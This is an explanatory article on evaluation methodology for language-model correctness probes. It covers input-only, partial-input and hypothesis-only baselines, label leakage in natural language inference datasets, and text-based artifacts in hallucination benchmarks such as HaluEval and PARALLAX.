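# Input-only and partial-input baselines for correctness probes

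## Correctness probes and baselines that never see the representation

A large language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a hidden state for every token, which is a list of usually a few thousand numbers that the next layer takes as input. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these hidden states, without changing the model, to predict some property of the text or of what the model will do next. A correctness probe predicts whether an answer or a statement is right.

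Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so a correctness probe that picked out the wrong ones would let a system withhold them. Probes could also help show whether a model has some internal trace of being right that its output does not show. Both uses depend on what the probe is picking up. A hidden state carries a good deal of information about the input text, including its length, vocabulary and layout. If the wrong answers in a dataset happen to be longer than the right ones, a probe can score well by tracking length, and we then learn nothing about correctness from its accuracy. The usual check is a baseline, a second classifier trained on the same labels without any hidden states from the model.

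### From items to a score

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) uses 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench. Di Cicco had Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, attempt each task once, ran the resulting code against the task's unit tests, and labelled the attempt "pass" or "fail". The probe's input is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any code. For each task, this state consists of 2,560 numbers at each layer.

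The classifier is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and squeezes the sum into a probability:

p(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant until p is high for the passes and low for the fails. With 2,560 weights and about 355 training tasks, the probe can overfit, because a linear classifier with more weights than examples can nearly always reproduce any labels, even random ones. Di Cicco therefore compresses the hidden states with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which they vary most, and penalises large weights. Di Cicco then scores the probe on the held-out fifth of the tasks and reports the average over 50 random splits. The layer is also chosen using only the training tasks, because choosing the layer that does best on the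 test tasks would mean using the test set to design the probe.

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method. It averages the hidden states for questions the model got right and subtracts the average for those the model got wrong. It then scores a new question by how far its hidden state lies along the resulting direction.

### What a good score leaves open

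The lowest reference point is the majority baseline, the accuracy of a classifier that always predicts the most common label. If a share q of the items is correct, the baseline is the larger of q and 1 − q. In Di Cicco's data, 266 of the 444 first attempts fail, so always predicting "fail" is 60% accurate.

Because accuracy depends so much on this balance, most studies instead report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct item scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A classifier that gives every item the same score has an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the mix of labels. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues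 (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, prefer AUROC for this reason, having found benchmarks on which a high accuracy was little better than always predicting the majority class.

AUROC deals with unbalanced labels and with nothing else. Here is an invented dataset of 1,000 answers, 700 of them correct:

| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 630 | 70 |
| Wrong | 60 | 240 |

The majority baseline is 70%. A probe that reaches 87% beats it by 17 points, which looks like a finding. But the rule "short means correct" gets 630 + 240 answers right, also 87%, and has an AUROC of 0.85. From the probe's score alone nobody can tell whether the hidden states contain anything about correctness or only the length of the answer. This is label leakage: features of the text other than correctness predict the correctness label. (The phrase has a different sense elsewhere, where test items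 slip into the training set.)

Shuffling the labels does not show whether a correctness probe relies on length. Probing research has long used control tasks to detect probes that are too flexible, because, as Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*, a probe can solve these tasks only by memorising. But random labels also break the link between length and correctness, so a probe that relies entirely on length will fail the shuffled task and appear to pass the control. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether a model trained on a benchmark's test items, therefore calls for both a task with randomised labels and the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences.

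### Two kinds of label

"Correct" can describe either a supplied text or the model's own behaviour. The sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true whichever model reads it, and a given program runs or fails regardless of the model. To label whether a model will answer "Canberra" when asked for the capital, the experimenter has to run the model and grade its output, and the label can differ between models. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues point out that most earlier work on model internals concerned the truth of complete statements, whereas their own probe predicts success before the model has written anything.

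Whether question difficulty counts as leakage depends on the claim being tested. Almost any model errs more often on hard questions, so difficulty is legitimate evidence for the claim "this score flags likely errors". It is a confound for the claim "the model's hidden states carry information about what this model knows", because predicting errors from difficulty does not require self-knowledge. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, compares this to a teacher who expects a wrong answer whenever the problem is hard, and who will often be right without watching the student. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, count as self-awareness only what remains after information about the question is removed. In a dataset that pairs every question with one right and one wrong supplied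 answer, difficulty cannot predict the label, because it is the same for both answers.

Length is a similar case. Making a factual statement longer does not make it truer, so if length predicts truth in a set of supplied statements, that is an accident of who wrote them. When a model writes its own solutions, the long ones are wrong more often than the short ones, so length is a real but shallow sign of error. A study therefore has to specify its claim before anyone can choose the right baseline for it.

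### What each baseline receives

Baselines differ in how much of the text they get and in how capable the reader is.

| Baseline | Input | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | Length, format, answer position, topic tags | The label follows from how someone assembled or sampled the items |
| Question only | The question's wording | Some questions are harder, or their topic gives them away |
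| Answer only | The answer's wording | Right and wrong answers differ in style, or the wrong ones are implausible on their face |
| Whole text, weak reader | Word counts from question and answer | Vocabulary goes with the label |
| Whole text, other model | The same text, read by another network | A capable outsider could make the same prediction |

Question metadata can reveal more about a probe's label than it appears to. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) tags 784 questions by domain and by a category that combines fame with date (well known, obscure, or later than the model's training data). The category roughly indicates difficulty when a probe predicts correctness. But it gives the label directly when a probe predicts whether a question postdates the training data, so Kazei leaves it out of that comparison.

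Question-only and answer-only baselines are partial-input baselines, which researchers first used widely on natural language inference, where they hid one of two sentences from the classifier. These baselines are informative because the task should require the hidden part. An answer-only baseline is worth running whenever right and wrong answers may come from different sources. *LUMOS* (2026), for example, trains a probe on one correct and one incorrect answer per question, and takes the incorrect one from the model's own generations where it can. If the correct one comes from an answer key, a classifier could learn to tell the answer key's style from the model's. Namjoo and colleagues use a deliberately simple answer-only baseline, with six features of the answer string that cover negation, hedging and length.

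The common weak baseline for whole texts uses TF-IDF, a word count that gives more weight to words that are frequent in the text and rare in the collection. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) feeds 10,000 such features, covering single words and two-word sequences, into a logistic regression. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tests increasingly complex features, from word counts through longer word sequences to sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a separate network that represent a sentence's meaning. Its labels describe the queries, so the baseline scores are the same whichever model the probe examines. When the labels record whether a model succeeded, the experimenter has to refit the baseline for each model.

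*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model as a baseline. It trains one probe on the hidden states of the model under study and another on the second model's hidden states for the same questions, both to predict whether the model under study is correct. The baseline therefore uses a representation, but not that model's.

A weak baseline's failure does not show that a dataset is free of leaks, since the leak may be in a feature nobody included. Success with a strong baseline does not prove there is a leak either, because a good language model given the full statement may use world knowledge to judge whether it is true. Even without the question, it may be able to rule out an absurd answer. Namjoo and colleagues find that when filters ask a pretrained model to answer truthfulness questions from the options alone, their success largely reflects world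 knowledge. Crude features miss a lot, but when six counts of negations and hedges predict the label, world knowledge does not explain the result.

*No Answer Needed* uses both question-only linear probes and question-only baselines, which are easy to confuse. The probes, named in the paper's subtitle, read the hidden states of the model under study after it has processed a question. The baselines, which the paper calls assessors, receive an embedding of the question's text from an unrelated OpenAI model and have no access to the model under study.

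A baseline that includes token confidence, the probability a model gave to the words it wrote, is not input-only, because token confidence comes from the probed model and can't be computed from the text alone. Kirin still counts it as a surface feature because measuring it doesn't require hidden states.

### Measuring the gain over a baseline

The obvious way to compare a probe with a baseline is to subtract the baseline's score from the probe's. The alternative is to train a classifier on the surface features and the representation together, then subtract the score of a classifier trained on the surface features alone. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, call the first method "baselined" probing and the second "conditional" probing, and show how the two can disagree. In their example, a representation encodes a word's part of speech only when the word itself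 leaves it ambiguous. A probe on that representation scores lower than a baseline given only the word, because most words are unambiguous, even though the representation contains exactly the information the baseline lacks.

The same thing can happen with the thousand invented answers. If a probe flags only 50 of the 60 short wrong answers, it is 75% accurate by itself, against 87% for the length rule, so the subtraction gives −12 points. Length and flag together get 630 + 240 + 50 answers right, or 92%, so the conditional gain is +5 points. An ideal classifier loses nothing by receiving extra features, so in principle the conditional gain is never smaller than the subtraction. Garg (2026) states this inequality for a rescaled version of both in *How High Is 0.6?*. A clearly positive subtraction is therefore harder to get than a clearly positive conditional gain, and a subtraction near zero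 doesn't show whether the probe adds information beyond length.

The conditional comparison can turn into a subtraction without anyone noticing. Kirin reports using PCA to compress 24,576 hidden dimensions together with a handful of surface features. The surface features kept 0.011% of the weight in one dataset, and the combined probe scored like one trained on hidden states alone. The remedy was to compress only the hidden states and add the surface features afterwards.

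Both comparisons need the same splits for every classifier. A fifth of 444 tasks is only 89, so one random test set can be noticeably easier than another. If the probe were tested on an easier set than the baseline, its gain would be partly luck. Sharing the splits removes much of that luck.

The splits should also keep all data from one question on the same side. Suppose a model gives four answers to a question it cannot solve, and three of them land in the training set. A probe that has learned to recognise the question will mark the fourth as wrong without using any information about the answer. Hidden states identify a question far more precisely than a length count does, so splitting a question across sets tends to inflate the probe's gain over the length baseline as well as its score. Kirin attributes inflated results in earlier work on the same model partly to this mistake. *Chain-of-Thought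 Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) also splits by question, because the states within one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated.

Grouping stops a probe from recognising individual questions, but the probe can still learn which kinds of question are hard. To rule that out, Kirin also measures how often the probe ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one to the same question. A question-only baseline always scores 0.5 on this test.

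Even after all of this, choosing among layers biases the comparison toward the probe. The probe's reported score is usually the best from several layers, and the best of many noisy scores is too high on average. Kazei compares the best of 29 layers with the best of four text baselines and warns that the expected gain would be slightly above zero even with no signal in the hidden states. Margins of a point or two in such a design are weak evidence.

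## Hypothesis-only baselines in natural language inference

Partial-input baselines first became common in natural language inference (NLI). Each NLI example pairs a premise, which describes a situation, with a hypothesis, which makes a claim about it. A classifier has to decide whether the hypothesis must be true given the premise (entailment), cannot be true (contradiction) or could be true or false (neutral). If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field," then "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, since the premise doesn't specify why the dogs are running.

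The label of a hypothesis depends on its premise. "A man is sleeping" follows from some premises and contradicts others, so a classifier that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than the majority baseline. In the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has about 570,000 pairs, that baseline is right about a third of the time, because crowd workers received a photo caption as the premise and wrote one entailed, one neutral and one contradictory hypothesis for it.

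### Predicting the label without the premise

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier, on the hypotheses alone. FastText treats a text as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences, so it can use very little grammar. It still labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, against 34.3% for the majority class. When they repeated the test on MultiNLI, a later corpus with premises from speech, fiction and other genres, fastText reached 53.9% on genres included in its training data and 52.3% on other genres, against about 35% for the majority class.

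To find the words responsible, they computed the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

This is zero when the word and the label are independent, and positive when they occur together more often than they would if independent. They also added 100 to every count so that a word seen only a few times could not rank at the top by chance.

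The cues are what we would expect from workers paid to write three sentences quickly. The easiest way to contradict a caption is to negate it, and "nobody", "no" and "never" are cues for contradiction. "Sleeping" and "cat" are too, the first because it rules out nearly any activity in a photo and the second probably because so many of the photos show dogs. For an entailment, workers replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "guitar" with "instrument" or "beach" with "outdoors". For a neutral sentence, they added a detail the caption didn't settle, such as a purpose or an adjective like "tall" or "sad".

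Hypothesis length is also a cue. The median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens, while 60% of entailments have 7 or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens are neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer are entailments.

Some of this probably comes from SNLI's instructions to its crowd workers, which included the example about the dogs. Its entailment contains "animals" and "outdoors" and leaves out the number of dogs, and its neutral sentence adds a purpose. Gururangan and colleagues think the example primed the workers to do the same.

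Removing the examples that contain a few predictive words would not fix the corpus. Even the most predictive words are fairly rare, so the 67% accuracy must come from many small cues. Removal can also create new cues. If we remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word then predicts neutral or entailment instead. Removing more cues can also discard most of the data. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, collected phrases of up to three words, sometimes with gaps, that occurred with one label more than half the time. "Video games", for instance, occurred with contradiction in 85.2% of cases. Removing every training pair that contained such a phrase left 4% of SNLI.

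### Ten datasets, and four where the baseline failed

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran the same kind of test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), using a neural network that reads the words of the hypothesis in order. People wrote the hypotheses in two of the datasets. In the others, either people labelled pairs that were mostly assembled by rule or by machine, or a program converted an older dataset into sentence pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the largest dataset first.

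| Dataset | Source of the pairs | Size | Majority class | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Written by people | 550,000 | 34 | 69 |
| MultiNLI | Written by people | 425,000 | 35 | 56 |
| SPR | Converted | 150,000 | 65 | 87 |
| FN+ | Converted | 150,000 | 57 | 61 |
| JOCI | Labelled by people | 30,000 | 57 | 63 |
| SciTail | Labelled by people | 25,000 | 60 | 67 |
| SICK | Labelled by people | 10,000 | 57 | 57 |
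| MPE | Labelled by people | 10,000 | 42 | 42 |
| ADD-1 | Labelled by people | 5,000 | 85 | 85 |
| DPR | Converted | 3,400 | 50 | 50 |

The hypothesis-only baseline beat the majority class on six datasets and matched it on the other four. The biggest gains came on datasets where people wrote the hypotheses, but Poliak and colleagues found no general trend by construction method. Dataset size may also explain the results, because the four datasets with no gain are the four smallest. A neural network may need more than a few thousand examples to learn a cue, so those four could still contain cues that the baseline missed.

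A hypothesis-only model can score at chance even when some hypotheses give away their labels, as happened with DPR. Each DPR premise contains an ambiguous pronoun, as in "People raise dogs because they are obedient", and the hypothesis repeats the sentence with a noun in place of the pronoun. The hypothesis therefore contains nearly everything in the premise, which Poliak and colleagues note should favour their baseline. A person could reject "People raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves" without seeing the premise. The network still scored only 50%, which reflects its own limits more than a lack of usable information in DPR's hypotheses.

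The baseline also succeeds for different reasons on different datasets. In SNLI, some words give away the label. All 52 hypotheses containing "Nobody" in the sample that Poliak and colleagues counted were contradictions. FN+ has few such words, but its makers produced hypotheses by swapping single words, and the bad swaps often broke the grammar. When Poliak and colleagues checked 50 hypotheses that the baseline had correctly marked as not entailed, only 20% were grammatical, compared with 88% of 50 it had correctly marked as entailed. In SPR, the baseline could correctly label "Experts were sentient" as true and "The campaign was sentient" as false without the premise, using knowledge about experts and campaigns rather than stylistic cues.

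### When language models write the hypotheses

Dataset makers now often use language models instead of crowd workers. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave three models the instructions that SNLI's workers had received and had them write new hypotheses for a third of the corpus's training premises. They then trained two types of hypothesis-only classifier on the results, one using naive Bayes, a simple word-count model, and the other using BERT, a pretrained language model. Accuracy is again in percent.

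| Writer of the hypotheses | Word counts | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| People (SNLI) | 64 | 72 |
| Mistral 7B | 80 | 86 |
| Llama-2 70B | 85 | 91 |
| GPT-4 | 92 | 96 |

Hypotheses written by all three models gave the label away more often than those written by people. Labeling errors can't explain this, since Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source and agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels, slightly more than for SNLI. GPT-4 was just very repetitive, and "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of its contradictions, in a training set of 133,629 pairs. The models also reused wording from the prompt, much as the crowd workers seem to have reused wording from the guidelines. "Sitting" and "couch" give away Mistral's contradictions, and both words appear in the prompt's example contradiction about the dogs.

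The BERT classifier trained on human-written hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, compared with 72% on human-written ones. GPT-4's hypotheses therefore appear to contain many of the same label-revealing patterns as the crowd workers', and to contain them more consistently. Any dataset whose wrong answers come from a language model could have the same problem, even if every label is correct.

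The original SNLI corpus is also still in use, with its cues intact. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, trains a hypothesis-only classifier on SNLI and, when training a full model, gives less weight to pairs on which that classifier is confident. The full model's accuracy fell slightly, from 89.3% to 89.1%. The share of test items on which it agreed with the hypothesis-only classifier fell from 49.85% to 45.00%, which Mathew interprets as a reduction in bias.

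This is weak evidence. Mathew gives the hypothesis-only accuracy as 57.7% in the abstract and 45.8% in the results. The higher figure can't come from the same test set as the other results, because two classifiers that are right on 89.1% and 57.7% of the items must both be right on at least 46.8% of them, and the reported agreement is only 45.00%. Agreement is also a poor measure of bias, because a perfect classifier that ignored every cue would still agree with the hypothesis-only one whenever the latter was right, which by the lower figure is 45.8% of the time. The paper does show that hypotheses alone still predict SNLI's labels better than chance, eight years after researchers first reported it, but we can't tell from it how well the remedy works.

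### Why a baseline at chance does not clear a dataset

After 2018, some dataset makers began to treat a failed partial-input baseline as a certificate of quality. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed why it isn't one, with a dataset they rigged themselves. They put one meaningless code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, and let the combination determine the label:

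| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise has A** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **Premise has C** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **Premise has E** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word occurs once with every label across the nine combinations. If the combinations are equally common, all three labels remain equally likely given only that the hypothesis contains B, or only that the premise contains A. The code words would therefore not help a hypothesis-only or premise-only baseline predict the label, but a classifier that sees both sentences could learn the nine combinations and label every item correctly without understanding either sentence.

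Real data contain milder versions. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others, presumably because workers made entailments by deleting words from the premise. No partial-input baseline can detect that overlap, because measuring it requires both sentences. Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only classifier one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items it had been getting wrong. One of the items it gained pairs the noun "camera" with the hypothesis "The young boy is crying." Children in these captions tend to smile at cameras, so the classifier could learn to answer "contradiction" even though a camera doesn't rule out crying.

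A hypothesis-only baseline can also fail because it wasn't trained to find the cues. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two large language models given only the hypotheses reached F1 scores (an accuracy measure that combines precision and recall) of 21% to 29%. Random guessing would give 33.3%, and the paper concludes that the dataset is robust against simple annotation artifacts. But the low scores could also come from models answering "neutral" nearly every time, which is a sensible reply when there is no premise and would score below a third on an F1 averaged over three balanced labels. We don't know whether the hypotheses contain cues until someone trains a classifier on them.

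### Why a strong baseline does not show what a full model uses

Gururangan and colleagues then tested whether the best NLI models of the time relied on the cues. They split the test set into "easy" items, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. Three models with overall accuracy of 85% to 87% on SNLI scored 92% to 93% on the easy items and only 69% to 73% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts.

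The accuracy gap between easy and hard items persisted in later models. Liu and colleagues built a stricter hard set, in which every cue phrase they had identified points to the wrong label. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 75.8% on it, compared with 98.9% on the easy items. But a model that only copied the hypothesis-only classifier would, by definition, get none of Gururangan and colleagues' hard items right. The models scored around 70% on those items, so they were doing much more than copying it.

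A hypothesis-only baseline can't show whether a model given both sentences relies on the hypothesis alone. Suppose that every contradiction in a dataset has "nobody" in its hypothesis and that no other hypothesis contains the word. A hypothesis-only classifier could then identify every contradiction. Suppose also that two models given both sentences always classify contradictions correctly, one by checking for "nobody" and the other by comparing the sentences. The test set would not distinguish them, but they would label a new pair differently. Given the premise "The room is empty" and the hypothesis "Nobody is in the room", the first model would output "contradiction" and the second "entailment".

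Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, wrote pairs of this kind by hand. They picked SNLI items that a hypothesis-only classifier or a simple word-count model had labelled correctly, kept the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise so that the label changed. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts the original premise, in which she walks the ox through a green field, but is entailed by the rewritten one, in which the ox carries her through the Sahara. They then tested a RoBERTa model trained on ordinary SNLI on 300 such pairs, and on another 300 from a related task.

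On edited SNLI items, the model's accuracy ranged from 76% to 90% for five of the six kinds of label change, but was only 42% when the edit turned a neutral pair into an entailment. The paper's description of accuracy as consistently above 70% is therefore wrong for that last kind. Accuracy averaged 73% across all six, compared with 91% on the unedited test set. The model clearly uses the premise, but the paper's title is still too strong. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude more carefully that a strong partial-input baseline is a warning that models might be ignoring the context, but doesn't prove that they are.

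Whether models ignore the premise seems to depend on the data. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, tested this automatically by replacing each premise with a random one from the same dataset. The new premise is almost always unrelated to the hypothesis, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should switch to "neutral". Models trained on MultiNLI switched only 47% to 82% of the time. On RTE, an older NLI dataset with weaker hypothesis cues, they switched at least 97% of the time.

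These results fit the idea that strong cues lead models to ignore the rest of the input, but those on SQuAD2.0, a reading task in which some questions have no answer in the passage, do not. Classifiers that saw only the question reached 98.5%, yet models trained on question and passage together changed their prediction about 98% of the time or more when the passage changed. A high baseline can therefore occur whether or not the full model uses the whole input. Elazar and colleagues also point out that a model that only checks whether the two sentences share words would pass the random-premise test, since random pairs rarely do.

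They also found that a model could score well without ignoring the premise. When they added mismatched pairs, labelled "neutral", to the MultiNLI training data, one model's switching rate rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. Test accuracy therefore did not distinguish a model that often ignored the premise from one that almost never did.

### From hypotheses to answers

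A dataset of right and wrong answers has the same structure as an NLI corpus:

| Natural language inference | Correctness dataset |
|---|---|
| Premise | Question |
| Hypothesis | Answer |
| Entailment or contradiction | Correct or incorrect |
| A worker writes a contradiction on request | A person or a model writes a wrong answer on request |
| Hypothesis-only baseline | Answer-only baseline |
| Classifier that sees both sentences | Probe on the hidden states after the model has read both texts |

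Researchers have also found that part of the input can help predict the right answer in story completion, multiple-choice questions and fact-checking. Poliak and colleagues took their idea partly from a task in which a system chooses the correct ending for a short story. An earlier team had set the best score on that task with a linear classifier that ignored the story and looked at the style of the endings. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) gave language models the options of multiple-choice questions without the questions, and the models clearly beat the majority baseline in 11 of 12 cases. The highest accuracy, 58.5%, was on HellaSwag, the only dataset in the comparison that pairs human-written right answers with model-written wrong ones. In fact-checking, the claim corresponds to the hypothesis and the evidence to the premise. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) describes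 earlier work in which classifiers that saw only the claim were competitive with ones that also read the evidence.

Both limits carry over to correctness probes. An answer-only baseline at chance doesn't rule out a leak, because the cue may lie in how the answer relates to the question. If wrong answers tended to repeat words from the question, word overlap would predict the label even though neither the question nor the answer does so alone. A baseline on the whole text can detect this only if its features compare the question with the answer. A linear classifier on separate word counts for each doesn't make that comparison.

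A strong answer-only baseline doesn't show that the probe uses the same cue. To test this, we can keep the answer and change the question, as Srikanth and Rudinger changed the premise. For example, "Canberra" is correct for "What is the capital of Australia?" but wrong for "What is the largest city in Australia?" A probe that responds only to the form of the answer will give it similar scores for both questions.

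The probe needs this test even if the language model passes it. In NLI, the whole model learns from the labels, but here only the probe does. The language model may therefore use the question well while the probe relies only on the length of the answer.

The comparison with NLI is less exact for what counts as chance. Like an NLI hypothesis, a bare number given as the answer to a sum is neither right nor wrong on its own. But the full-sentence answers in many hallucination datasets can be recognizably false without the question, so beating chance on them is not necessarily evidence of a leak.

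## Hallucination benchmarks whose answer text gives away the label

A hallucination is a fluent statement from a language model that is false or unsupported by its source documents. Researchers often train and test correctness probes on hallucination benchmarks, which contain questions with answers labelled correct or hallucinated. Some benchmarks supply a right and a wrong answer to each question, while in others the model under study writes the answers.

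When a benchmark supplies the answers, the right and wrong ones often have different writers. For HaluEval, a widely used benchmark, ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated answers and a filtering step then selected among them (*HaluEval*, 2023). *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) finds that hallucinated answers tend to be longer, both in HaluEval and in answers that models wrote themselves. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) analyses a financial corpus of 15,443 answer pairs in which hallucinated answers average 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0.

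Such differences don't help a reader who doesn't know about them. ChatGPT was only 62.59% accurate at recognising hallucinations in HaluEval's question-answering part, according to a summary in *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation* (2025). A probe has an advantage over ChatGPT because it trains on labelled examples and can learn that long answers are usually wrong.

### One text baseline on six corpora

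In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) ran 22 detection methods on six corpora with Llama-3.3-70B, and a few of the methods on eleven other models. They classify four of the corpora as having supplied answers ("teacher-forced") and two as having generated answers. Their text baseline, TXTEMB, compares the words of the hallucinated answer with those of a reference answer and uses nothing from inside the model.

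The table compares TXTEMB with two supervised probes. The version of SAPLMA (2023) used here is a logistic regression on the last token's hidden state at one layer. DRIFT, introduced by Hussain and Kantarcioglu, averages the hidden states over the answer at four layers and trains a logistic regression on the differences between layers. All scores are AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Corpus | Answers, as classified | Items | TXTEMB | SAPLMA | DRIFT |
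|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general questions) | Supplied | 500 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Legal (court cases) | Supplied | 499 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| MedHallu (medicine) | Supplied | 500 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Supplied | 1,634 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| HaluBench (several domains) | Generated | 500 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth (answers from documents) | Generated | 500 | none | 0.46 | 0.47 |

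Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that the way benchmarks are built explains much of the field's reported progress. Their strongest evidence comes from HaluEval, where comparing words does as well as the best detectors. When they replaced HaluEval's supplied answers with generated ones, DRIFT's score fell from 0.96 to 0.62.

The rest of the table supports the conclusion less well. On the legal corpus, TXTEMB scores 0.89 and both probes are near chance, so the probes did not pick up whatever cue the text contains. According to a diagram in the paper, TXTEMB explains 81% of the variance in the methods' scores on the four supplied-answer corpora. But TXTEMB has only one score per corpus, so it can only explain differences between corpora. Those differences account for about 5% of the variance in the paper's results table, since the scores on HaluEval alone range from 0.43 to 1.00.

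The same diagram puts TXTEMB at about 0.50 on both generated-answer corpora, which would mean that their answer text does not give away the label. But the results table has 0.77 for HaluBench and no score for RAGTruth. The paper probably used the 0.77, because it reports that DRIFT beats TXTEMB by 0.144 on HaluBench, and subtracting that from DRIFT's unrounded score of 0.915 gives 0.771.

### What TXTEMB measures

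The formula for TXTEMB is

s = cos( tfidf(r_hal), tfidf(r_ref) )

where r_hal is the hallucinated answer and r_ref the reference answer. Each answer becomes a list of TF-IDF word weights, and the cosine is 0 if the two share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions.

This gives one number for a pair of answers, but an AUROC requires a score for each answer. If both answers in a pair received the same number, the right and wrong answers would have identical sets of scores and the AUROC would be exactly 0.5. Perhaps TXTEMB compares each answer with the reference. A right answer that is itself the reference would then always score 1, and a wrong one would score less unless it used the same words. That could produce the 0.98 on HaluEval. To produce the 0.69 on TruthfulQA, though, 62% of the wrong answers would have to contain exactly the same words as the right ones,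 in any order. The paper and its appendices don't specify how a single answer gets its score, so although right and wrong answers seem to differ in wording, the AUROCs are hard to interpret beyond that.

TXTEMB also needs a reference answer, and someone who already has one doesn't need a hallucination detector. It is therefore a way to diagnose datasets rather than an alternative to a probe. It also isn't an input-only baseline in the usual sense, because it may receive information that the probe lacks. For example, if the right answer to a question is "Canberra" and the wrong one is "Sydney", comparing each with the reference separates them perfectly, but a classifier trained on other questions couldn't tell them apart by style.

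So it matters whether the probed model's input includes the reference. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that HaluEval, MedHallu and TruthfulQA present the right and the hallucinated answer in the same prompt, so a probe can pick up the difference between them. But this pairing doesn't seem to be a property of the datasets. *aiXamine* (2025), a safety evaluation platform that includes HaluEval, describes each prompt as containing either factual or hallucinated content. One of the studies discussed below also gives its models one answer at a time, on both HaluEval and TruthfulQA. Even the methods section of *PARALLAX* describes a pass over a prompt and a single response.

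If both answers are in the prompt, Hussain and Kantarcioglu probably put them there. They may also have confused the prompt used to make the dataset with the prompt later given to Llama. Their explanation for MedHallu is that GPT-4 had the reference in its prompt when it wrote the answer pairs, which only describes how the dataset was made.

HaluEval could still leak the label with one answer per prompt, because ChatGPT's false answers may be recognisable by length and style. A word-count classifier trained on single answers, with the same splits as the probe, would test this. *PARALLAX* doesn't report one.

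### The 0.05 rule

Hussain and Kantarcioglu flag a method's result on a corpus as an artifact if its AUROC is within 0.05 of TXTEMB's. They chose 0.05 because it exceeds the typical uncertainty of their scores, about ±0.024.

On HaluEval, every accurate method gets flagged because TXTEMB scores 0.98 out of a maximum of 1. Even a detector that correctly identified every hallucination by checking the facts would score only 0.02 higher. Less accurate methods can avoid the flag even if they rely on the same cue as TXTEMB. HaMI, another supervised probe, scores 0.86 and is not flagged, although it may be using that cue badly.

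The threshold also separates results that the paper treats as equal. On TruthfulQA, SAPLMA beats TXTEMB by 0.06 and DRIFT beats it by 0.04, so DRIFT should get a flag and SAPLMA should not. Hussain and Kantarcioglu call the two probes statistically indistinguishable and flag neither. On HaluEval, they flag a slightly simplified version of DRIFT that scores 0.95 but not DRIFT itself, which scores 0.96. They then list the 0.96 as the corpus's best artifact-free result, even though it is lower than the score of the text baseline that is supposed to reveal artifacts.

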